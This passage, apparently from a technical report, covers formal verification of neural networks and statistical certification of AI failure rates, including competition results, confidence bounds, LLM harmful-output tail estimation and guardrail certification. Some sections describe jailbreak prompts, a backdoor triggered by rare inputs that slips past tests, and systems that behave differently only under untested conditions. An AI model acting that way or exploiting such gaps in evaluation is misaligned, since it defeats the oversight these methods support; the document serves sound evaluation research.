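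So nobody can now cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that complete verification of neural networks must take exponential time, but its refutation does not provide a fast verifier. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation yields faster algorithms only for problems that can be translated into 3-SAT with almost no growth in size, and even growth by a factor of log n is too much. Translating a neural network's arithmetic into logic takes many variables for each unit, which could easily cancel any saving.

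Most results that rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) can rely on a weaker hypothesis instead. Stearns and Hunt proposed this Satisfiability Hypothesis in 1990. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power n¹⁻ᵋ steps, for any fixed ε above zero. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) confirms that the new algorithms do not reduce the exponent to n¹⁻ᵋ for any such ε. The two hypotheses differ little in practice. At n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is 933 instead of 1,000.

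| Claim | What it rests on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verification of ReLU networks has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | Open, widely believed |
| It takes 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c | Exponential Time Hypothesis | This argument no longer works |
| It takes nearly exponential time | Satisfiability Hypothesis | Open, plausible |
| Verifying hard-attention transformers on inputs of any length has no polynomial-time algorithm | Nothing unproved | Proved |
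| Certifying the all-zero neuron takes 2ᵈ black-box queries | Nothing unproved | Proved |

The last row gives a number of queries, which no faster algorithm could change. For ReLU networks, Agarwal's Theorem 1 relies only on P ≠ NP, so the refutation does not affect it.

### Agarwal's three-way trade-off

Agarwal combines the semantic barrier with her query barrier into a *trilemma*, in which a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. She gives a procedure for each pair.

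| Keeps | Gives up | Agarwal's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Tractability | Solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou, which work through every case and can take exponential time |
| Soundness and tractability | Completeness | Bound propagation over a limited region of inputs |
| Completeness and tractability | Soundness | Certifying every system whose score on some substitute measure, such as a reward model, is high enough |

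The first procedure is the right choice for a small component whose inputs have known limits. Agarwal suggests it for embedded controllers and safety-critical classifiers. She adds that the solver must check the same network the company deploys, and that the written property must capture what people care about.

Her description of the second procedure conflates two limitations. A procedure may certify the property only on a limited region, or it may fail to certify a claim that is true. Incompleteness is the second limitation, and it comes from loose bounds, whatever the size of the region. Interval propagation certified relu(x) + 1 ≥ 1 on the whole real line, but failed to certify a true claim about relu(x) − relu(x − 1) on an interval of length 1.

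The third procedure isn't complete, because the verifier rejects a perfectly aligned system if the reward model gives it a low score. Agarwal grants that the procedure is complete only relative to the substitute measure. Of her examples, only the verifier that certifies everything keeps both completeness and tractability. A more useful way to relax soundness is to use random tests, which carry a small, known risk of certifying a misaligned system.

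The same program can belong in the first or the second row. A branch-and-bound verifier is complete if it can run as long as it needs. With a time limit, it is sound and tractable, but it returns no verdict on the cases it has not finished.

### An experiment with 32 hidden units

To confirm the trilemma on a trained network, Agarwal built one with two inputs, 32 hidden ReLU units and one output. She trained it to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1, and it reached 95 percent accuracy on a grid of test points. She then ran interval propagation on ten nested boxes, covering from 4 to 100 percent of that square.

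The verifier certified boxes covering up to 49 percent of the square but was inconclusive for those covering 64 percent or more. For the whole square, the lower bound on the output was 0.0002, far below the required 0.5. Agarwal takes this as a measure of "the gap that Theorem 2 guarantees must exist", where Theorem 2 is the query barrier.

The experiment can't show that. Interval propagation makes no queries, so a limit on queries could not have stopped it. The square is also a bounded region, while she states the barrier for open-ended domains.

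The verifier may have been right not to certify the property. If any of the grid points that the network gets wrong lie inside the square, the property is false, and a sound verifier cannot certify it. The figure of 0.0002 doesn't settle the question, because it is only a lower bound. The network's true minimum on the square could be 0.01 or 0.6, and the failure to certify would be an example of incompleteness only if it were 0.6.

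A complete verifier could have settled the question almost instantly. Each hidden unit switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and checking all the corners gives the exact minimum over the square. Nearly all of the 2³² (about four billion) on-off combinations of the 32 units are impossible with only two inputs.

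The experiment does illustrate that a single pass of interval propagation gives looser bounds on larger boxes. The hand calculation on [2, 3] showed the same thing with two units, and in that case the true answer was known.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on practical limits comes from an annual competition in which the organizers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. Each task, or *instance*, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 25 sets of tasks that year. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 sets.

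The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. Its results on some of the sets were:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
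| Logic puzzles written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Verifying a network can take far less computation in practice than in the worst case, as the aircraft networks show. Each has 300 hidden units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations. When researchers first checked these networks' properties, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers finished checking all of the properties with a limit of about two minutes each.

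A network's size is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The winner solved every instance for a classifier with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two thirds for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the transformer set excluded instances that a simple method could prove. Still, attention involves operations that are harder to bound than ReLU units, and the designers had already made these transformers unusually shallow and narrow.

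Splitting clearly matters. One entry, SuperSimple, deliberately left it out. It searched for violations and then tried to prove the property with bounds from the same family as the winner's. It proved 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982, though running without a graphics processor may account for part of the difference.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. One set of tasks used image classifiers trained this way. The classifiers were right on about 57 percent of CIFAR-10 images. On about 35 percent, they were both right and provably stable when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. Even with this training, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 properties.

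Most of these proofs cover only a tiny part of the input domain. A typical proof shows that a classifier gives the same answer for every image close to one photograph. In the vision transformer tasks, each of 3,072 values may change by up to 1/255. If we treat brightness as continuous, such a proof covers infinitely many images, but at most about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible images. The controller tasks are the main exception, because their properties must hold everywhere in a bounded state space. The networks in those tasks are correspondingly small, and half of the properties turned out to be false.

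A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main track, the organizers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for one leading verifier, 58 for another and one for the winner. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, far more than the winner could prove. ACT's reports may be correct, but the competition has no way to check them. A report that a property holds counts as correct unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had removed the instances for which they could find a counterexample. ACT had ten incorrect results on other tasks.

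Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. They also warn that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks run with rounded numbers. A network that passes verification by a very small margin may therefore fail on an actual chip.

(The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances with no incorrect results. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.)

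### How far this is from a language model

The competition did include one set of text tasks, called safeNLP. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters uses the list to classify the sentence, for example as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks whether the classification stays the same for every list in a box that contains several rewordings of one sentence. The two best verifiers solved all 1,080 instances and found violations in 662 of them.

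These proofs cover only the steps after the language model has converted a sentence into numbers. They guarantee nothing about a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box. A violation may also occur at a point in the box that no sentence would produce.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a zonotope method to the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method tries to prove that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40 percent of 50 samples. But its raw error estimates were sometimes too small, so the certificates rely on a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 had produced some unsound certificates. With a factor of 2, the researchers found none in 450 checks, but a limited number of checks doesn't prove that the factor is always large enough.

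Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. The difference in what has to be proved is probably more important than the difference in size. Whether an assistant ever reveals a password depends on whole answers, which the model produces one token at a time, adding each token to the input for the next. The proof also has to cover every prompt, whereas each GPT-2 certificate covers only inputs very close to a single prompt.

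A verifier could in principle cover every prompt in one pass by letting each number that represents a token range over all the values it takes anywhere in the vocabulary. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, a single calculation would cover all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them. The resulting bounds would be valid, but almost certainly so wide that they excluded no answer.

Some designs keep the bounds from widening so quickly. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested models that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. As the distance between the changed token and the end of the text grew, the bounds became useless for two older designs, GRU and LSTM, but not for Mamba. Mamba multiplies each number in its memory by a factor that is never negative, which keeps the ends of a range in order and adds no slack, unlike the subtraction in relu(x) − relu(x − 1). A developer who wants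 a certificate can therefore choose an architecture that makes one easier to obtain. However, the tested models were small document classifiers, and the certified property was again stability under slight changes.

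## Certifying a low failure rate from random tests

Random tests can support a weaker claim than "it never fails", namely that the system fails on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from a stated distribution D. This works because the developer finishes the system before the tester draws the inputs, so nobody can build a system around those particular tests. Any finished system fails on some fixed share of D, and each random input has that probability of causing a failure.

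The rivals still exist, but many of them no longer make the certificate false. Suppose a neuron misbehaves on one secret string of 100 bits, and D gives every string the same probability. The neuron will almost certainly pass any feasible number of random tests, but its failure rate is only about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the certificate is correct that it fails on less than one input in a thousand.

### How many clean tests a bound needs

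Suppose the system's failure rate is ε or more. It passes one random test with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so it passes m independent tests with a probability of at most

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm).

Let η be the risk the certifier will accept of certifying such a system. The right-hand side is at most η when

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

For ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05, this gives 3.00/0.001, or about 3,000 tests. The exact calculation with (1 − ε)ᵐ gives 2,995, a figure that also appears in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). The formula works for any region of inputs a tester wants to hit. For example, with the two threshold systems that differ on 2 percent of inputs, about 3/0.02 = 150 random inputs give a 95 percent chance of including at least one on which they differ.

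The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs or the size of the system, so a model with a trillion parameters and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts needs the same 3,000 tests as a dose controller with three units. The formula also holds if the system chooses its words partly at random. Each test then consists of one random input and one random answer, and the failure rate is an average over both.

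Reducing the risk η from 5 percent to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many tests, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of 1/η. Reducing ε by the same factor of 50,000 takes 50,000 times as many tests.

A certifier who requires zero failures will also reject many systems that meet the bound. If the bound is one failure in 1,000 inputs, a system that fails once in 10,000 inputs has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, yet it passes 3,000 tests without a failure only 74 percent of the time. A system that fails once in 2,000 inputs passes only 22 percent of the time.

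### What a clean run leaves open

The same calculation can start from the number of tests. If n tests produce no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = η, which is

p = 1 − η^(1/n), or about 3/n at 95 percent confidence.

Statisticians often call this the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

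After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003. If a service handles a billion requests a day, up to about 300,000 failures a day are compatible with that result. There may be none, but 10,000 tests can't establish that. To bring the bound down to one in a billion, or about one failure a day, the certifier needs about three billion clean tests, as many as the requests the service handles in three days.

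The 95 percent describes the test procedure. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run. The probability that this particular system is below 3/n may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the certifier believed before the tests. If nearly all systems submitted for testing had failure rates above 3/n, most of those that passed could also be above 3/n.

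Kaur measures how much a clean run should change someone's beliefs by comparing two possible failure rates, one half the other. The example is a run of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. A clean run is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent, so it is very weak evidence when the rates being compared are that low.

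A single failure can even count in the system's favor. A failure rate of 1 percent should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favors a rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by a factor of about seven, though it still refutes the claim that the system never fails. For very rare failures, even larger benchmarks provide only weak evidence. If a failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then 100,000 prompts without a failure can't shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by a factor of two.

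Kaur's solution is to use tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attack then favors safety by a factor of nine. Equally strong evidence would otherwise take roughly 4,400 prompts at a failure rate of 0.1 percent. But this method requires knowing both of the attack's success rates. The factor of nine is a guess if the attack nearly always succeeds against known unsafe systems but has never been tried on one like the system under test.

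### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the standard tool is the interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its upper end is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have probability η:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = η, summing over i = 0, 1, ..., k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. At any failure rate above the upper end, k or fewer failures would have probability less than η. The lower end is the rate at which k *or more* failures would have probability η. When k = 0, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper end is the bound for a run with no failures.

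The true failure rate can fall below or above a two-sided interval, so the certifier usually assigns half the allowed risk of error to each end. Ten failures in 10,000 tests then give a 95 percent interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018. If none of n tests fails, splitting the risk raises the upper end from 3/n to about 3.7/n, so two certificates based on the same tests may state slightly different bounds.

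Allowing some failures requires more tests, but more good systems pass. Each row below supports a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a system failing once in 2,000 inputs passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 32% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 76% |

The certifier has to choose the row before testing. Suppose they plan for 2,995 tests with no failures, see one failure, and then decide to continue to 4,742 tests and accept that one failure. A system that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 inputs then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its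 own calculation of the risk.

### Bounds and forecasts for language models

To apply this to a language model, someone must define D precisely enough to sample from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for doing so. The certifier writes a program that picks random items from a graph, such as an obstacle and a type of weather, and assembles them into a prompt. The program does this independently for each test. A separate program grades each answer, and the results go into the Clopper–Pearson formula.

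In one of their experiments, the researchers used a driving simulator to produce 200 scenes in which the car could turn right, then asked two models that accept images whether a right turn was possible. For Qwen2-VL, the 95 percent interval for the probability of a correct answer was 0.78 to 0.88 in clear weather and 0.03 to 0.10 in heavy rain. For Llava, it was 0.89 to 0.96 in clear weather and 0.50 to 0.62 in heavy rain.

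These bounds are proved for a distribution of prompts, if the draws are independent. Two hundred tests were enough to show that Qwen2-VL fails at least 90 percent of the time in the rain. That number would be far too small to certify that a model drives well, because the bound would still allow a failure rate of about 1.8 percent even if all 200 answers were correct.

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested whether models reveal private email addresses when a prompt includes random instructions meant to break their safety training. For each of 50 prompts, they used a tool called Beaver to calculate bounds on the probability of a safe answer, taking into account everything the model might write. They then combined the 50 results with another formula, suited to numbers between 0 and 1. Over ten such sets of prompts, the lower and upper bounds for Qwen-3 averaged 0.52 and 0.76. When they instead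 took one answer per prompt with the model's default settings, the bounds were 0.94 and 0.99. The settings that control how a model picks its words are part of the system, so a certificate for the default settings may not hold for a customer who changes them.

When failures are much rarer than one in n, n random tests usually find none, and the interval for the failure rate starts at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gets a better lower bound for a single prompt by searching for harmful answers instead of sampling at random. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of any opening of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an opening is already harmful, every answer that continues it is harmful too. The total probability of the separate harmful openings found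 so far is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. If the search finds two separate openings with probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, the model's probability of failing on that prompt is at least 5 in 10 million.

The tree is much too large to search completely. Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal values during harmful and harmless answers, then prioritize branches whose values point in the harmful direction. They have no proof that this finds the worst branches, but choosing branches poorly would only make the bound lower, and it would still be correct. Unlike a Clopper–Pearson interval, the bound cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

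With a budget of 1,000 tokens, they asked the small model Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of a bomb. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful answer and gave an interval from 0 to about 0.05 for the probability of one. With the same budget, the search gave a proven lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷. For the model Phi-4 and a more innocent wording, the best lower bound was only 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A certifier can use such a bound to reject the claim that a model never gives a harmful answer, but not to support the claim that the model is safe. The gap between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.05 is also still very large.

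Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how many harmful answers a test can miss when it checks only one answer per prompt. They put 313 harmful questions to five models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the questions. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 percent.

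Drawing 10,000 answers per question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal values to make an unsafe version, draw answers from that version, and correct for the difference in probabilities. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.1 and the real model gives it with probability 0.0001, each occurrence counts as 0.001 of a failure. The average over many samples estimates the real model's failure rate on that question. The method agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

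This is an estimate for one prompt, with no proved bound. It is right on average but can be badly wrong in a particular run. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces some harmful answer that the real model does give, most runs will not include that answer, and their estimates will be too low.

A result for one prompt may also be a poor guide to results for the same question in other words. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at drawing out harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully went from about one in a million to 0.19.

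For a whole distribution of prompts, the certifier needs to know how bad the worst prompts are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this from a small test set. Each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, and a larger set of prompts will tend to contain a worse one. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions and large n,

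−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−s)

for some constants C and s. Jones and colleagues fit the two constants to the ten worst prompts in the test set and then extend the curve.

Suppose Q is e⁻¹⁶ (about one in nine million) for n = 100, and e⁻⁸ (about one in 3,000) for n = 1,000. The exponent halves when n grows tenfold, so extending the pattern gives a forecast of e⁻⁴, or 1.8 percent, for n = 10,000 and e⁻², or 14 percent, for n = 100,000. The developer would have a warning about prompts that nobody has tried, even though the model almost certainly never misbehaved during the test.

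They tested the method on generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 90,000, the predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 86 percent of the time. Over all their test sizes, 34 percent of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

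The forecast rests on a fitted tail, and no theorem limits its error for a given model. The experiments extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the curve might bend beyond that range. A backdoor is the clearest example of how the forecast could fail. If one prompt in a million triggers the backdoor and similar prompts don't, the ten worst of 900 ordinary prompts will contain no trace of it. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. Forecasts like these seem most useful for deciding where to look and when to delay a release. They are weaker grounds for a certificate than a test run with no failures, which at least has a known risk of error.

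### Fixes, retests and picking the best of several

The formula assumes that the system doesn't depend on the tests. Developers often break this assumption when they fix failures. Suppose a system fails on 1 percent of inputs, and a test on 3,000 random inputs finds 30 failures. The developer adds a rule that blocks exactly those 30 inputs, in effect building the rival from the record of queries, and runs the same test again. The system now passes all 3,000, but its failure rate is still about 1 percent.

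A good repair would also remove similar failures, but passing the old tests can't show that it did. The simplest solution is to draw 3,000 new inputs after the fix. However, repeating this until a run has no failures can certify a system that never improved. If every fix is useless and the failure rate stays at one in 1,000, each new run still has a 5 percent chance of having no failures. Over ten runs, the chance that at least one has no failures is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

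The certifier can prevent this by dividing the total risk among the rounds, for instance by allowing 2.5 percent for the first round, 1.25 percent for the second, and half as much for each round after that. The total stays below 5 percent however many rounds there are. With ε = 0.001, the first round needs about 3,700 tests, and each later round needs about 700 more than the one before.

The same problem arises when a developer tests many versions of a system and keeps the best. If N candidates all have failure rates of ε or more, the chance that at least one of them passes m tests is at most N times the chance for one, so the certifier needs

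N · e^(−εm) ≤ η, or m ≥ ln(N/η) / ε.

The correction replaces ln(1/η) with ln(N/η), where N counts every candidate the developer tried, including the ones they threw away. For ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05, choosing among 20 candidates takes about 6,000 tests instead of 3,000, and choosing among a million takes about 16,800. All candidates can share the same tests, because the bound doesn't require the candidates' results to be independent of each other.

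Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply this correction to guardrails in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. Their guardrail is a language model instructed to read each message and block attacks. They generate 20 versions of the instructions from one set of data, then test all 20 on another. They want a version that misses at most a given share of attacks and blocks as few harmless messages as possible. They accept a total risk of 10 percent, so each version gets 0.5 percent.

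On a benchmark with 903 attacks in the certification set, a single guardrail chosen in advance could miss about 78 attacks and still be certified to miss at most 10 percent. With the correction for 20 candidates, each may miss only about 67. In 4 of 12 settings, no candidate passed and the method returned nothing, which is the right outcome when the evidence is too weak.

Their second method rewrites the instructions based on how earlier versions performed, which would normally require new data each time. It avoids this by limiting the information the search gets from the certification set. For each new version, a program calculates a bound from the training data. If that bound is worse than the one from the certification set, the program reports only the training bound. Otherwise it reports a rounded figure from the certification set and counts it toward a fixed limit. The search stops when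 it reaches that limit.

This method found a version that passed in all 12 settings. To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues divided one benchmark at random 50 times and repeated the search each time with a limit of 20 percent. The method certified a version in 49 of the 50 cases, and all 49 versions missed fewer than 20 percent of the attacks in a separate test set. The theory allows an error in up to 10 percent of cases, so the method was more conservative in this check than it had to be.

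A certificate that covers several properties needs the same correction. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists seven kinds of critical error, such as reading the wrong amount or the wrong currency. Bounding all seven rates at one in 1,000 with a total risk of 5 percent requires, for each kind, about ln(7/0.05)/0.001, or 4,900, test cases without an error of that kind.

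### A grader that misses failures

A failure only counts if the grader notices it. Suppose the grader catches a share s of the failures. A clean run of n tests then shows that s times the failure rate is at most 3/n, so the failure rate is at most 3/(sn). If the grader catches half of the failures, 3,000 clean tests support a bound of 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

The certifier also has to measure s. If the grader catches all of 50 known failures, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on s is 0.94 at 95 percent confidence. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 10 percent. The known failures must also resemble the ones the system would produce. If the grader searches for the exact password and the assistant spells it backwards, s is zero, and no number of tests will detect the leak. Angell and colleagues raise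 the more worrying possibility that a capable misaligned system produces harmful answers the grader can't recognize.

False alarms cause the opposite problem by making a system look worse than it is. If the grader wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 tests on average, a system that never fails has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 tests with no reported failures. People can review the reported failures and remove the mistakes if they judge by a rule written beforehand. Reviewing only those reports won't find failures that the grader missed.

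The failure rate therefore depends on both the system and the grading rule. Kaur points out that a stricter rule can turn a rare failure into a common one by counting borderline answers. In the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. Their lower bound is exact for that rule. But the rule would also count a refusal that named one of the chemicals, so the bound is less certain for the rate of answers that are actually harmful.

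### Tests that are not independent

Repeated answers to one prompt can reveal less than the same number of answers to different prompts. Suppose a system always fails on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest, and a tester draws 100 prompts at random and collects 30 answers to each. The tester will see a failure only if at least one of the 100 prompts is in that 1 percent. The chance of missing the failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. With 3,000 separate prompts, it would be less than one in a trillion. Repeated answers help find failures that occur at random on a given prompt, but they can't replace new prompts.

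This makes some published failure rates of zero hard to use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results in AI developers' reports. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts allowed ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the task's complexity. None of these numbers can simply be used as n in the 3/n rule. A "0%" reported without counts is even harder to use, because it could be four failures in 1,000 rounded to a whole percentage.

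Tests can also affect one another through the graders and outside tools they share. Chaudhary and colleagues require every grader and tool to start afresh for each test and to behave the same way throughout. If a language model grades all the answers in one long conversation, its earlier verdicts may influence later ones.

Agents that make many linked attempts raise another difficulty, because a hidden common cause can make the attempts succeed or fail together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two steps. With probability r, every attempt in a campaign succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. If r is 1 percent, the agent completes both steps in one campaign out of 100. But tests that start each step afresh will show a 1 percent success rate for each step, and multiplying those rates gives an estimate of one in 10,000.

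Even without a common cause, the same clean run of tests can support very different claims about a campaign of repeated attempts. They consider a dangerous task with four steps. The tester starts the agent just before each step, and it fails ten times out of ten. They ask how many attempts the agent could make while its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. Their formula allows 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than in the tests, whatever happened earlier in the campaign.

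## Checking whether the test inputs resemble real use

A failure-rate certificate covers only the distribution the tester drew inputs from. Suppose engineers test a self-driving car mostly on dry roads and hardly at all in snow, but one buyer lives where it snows all winter and drives through snow on nearly every trip. This example comes from Srivastava, who calculates in a February 2026 paper how misleading tests can be in such a case.

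Suppose a car fails on 0.1 percent of trips on dry roads and 2 percent of trips in snow. If one test trip in a million has snow and the rest are on dry roads, the measured failure rate will be about 0.1 percent. With the same car, a driver who meets snow on a tenth of trips has a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 percent, and someone who drives only in snow has a failure rate of 2 percent.

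In Srivastava's other example, developers test a language model on text with few abusive messages, but some customers then address it abusively most of the time. The condition that matters may also be something nobody would think to name. The analysis requires only that the system treat some inputs differently from the rest.

### How wrong an estimate from tests can be

Srivastava compares a safe system with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs unless a certain condition holds. The condition holds with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in use. (In the previous section, ε was the bound on the failure rate.) Every outcome has a *loss* between 0 and 1, and L is how much the unsafe system's average loss rises when the condition holds. If a failure has a loss of 1 and any other outcome has a loss of 0, the average loss is the failure rate.

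The tester draws m random inputs from the test distribution and has to estimate the average loss in use.

1. On any one test, the two systems can differ only if the condition holds, so the probability of seeing a difference is at most ε.
2. The tests are independent, so the probability that none of the m tests meets the condition is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case both systems leave the same record.
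3. In use, the unsafe system's average loss is higher by at least δL.
4. Suppose a coin toss decides which system the tester gets. When the records are the same, the tester has an even chance of putting the estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two average losses. Such an estimate is off by at least half the gap, or δL/2.

Multiplying these together gives (1 − ε)ᵐ × 1/2 × δL/2. For at least one of the two systems, the expected error is therefore at least

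(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose the condition holds on one test input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶) and one real input in ten (δ = 0.1), and the unsafe system always fails when it does (L = 1). With m = 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.025 × 0.99, or about 0.025. The unsafe system will probably pass every test, which would support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that its failure rate is at most 0.03 percent. That claim is correct for the test distribution, but the system fails on 10 percent of real inputs.

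The bound stays close to its maximum until mε approaches 1, and then falls quickly. For 10,000 tests, with δ = 0.1 and L = 1:

| Probability of the condition in testing | Chance that at least one test meets it | Lower bound on the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.025 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 0.009 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.000001 |

The bound is loose by a factor of two. If both systems leave the same record, the tester gives the same estimate for both, and the two errors add up to at least δL. Their average is therefore at least δL/2, so the 4 in the formula can be replaced with a 2. This raises the bound on the expected error in the example to about 0.05. The bound can't be raised much further, because a tester who always answers 0.05 is off by only 0.05 for systems with failure rates of 0 and 0.1.

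The theorem applies to testers who take whatever inputs the test distribution provides. A tester who thinks of snow can drive in snow on purpose, measure the failure rate there, and weight it by how often each buyer will drive in snow. So the bound matters most for conditions that nobody has thought of or that the tester can't reproduce. Srivastava also acknowledges that the theorems describe worst cases and do not show that ordinary training produces such systems.

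### Testers who choose their own inputs

For testers who may try any input, and may choose each one in light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a lower bound of

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers this is about 0.00000025, a hundred thousand times smaller than before. The formula contains ε rather than δ because the proof hides the condition in the randomly placed set described earlier. The probability that any of m queries lands in that set is at most mε, however the tester chooses them. Every input, including those in real use, has the same probability ε of being in the set, so on average the condition also holds on a share ε of real use. The two systems' average losses in use then differ by only about εL.

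The proof depends on real use covering far more inputs than the tester can try, a condition missing from the theorem. If customers only sent the same 100 prompts, a tester who knew them could try them all and make no error, at least if the system always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

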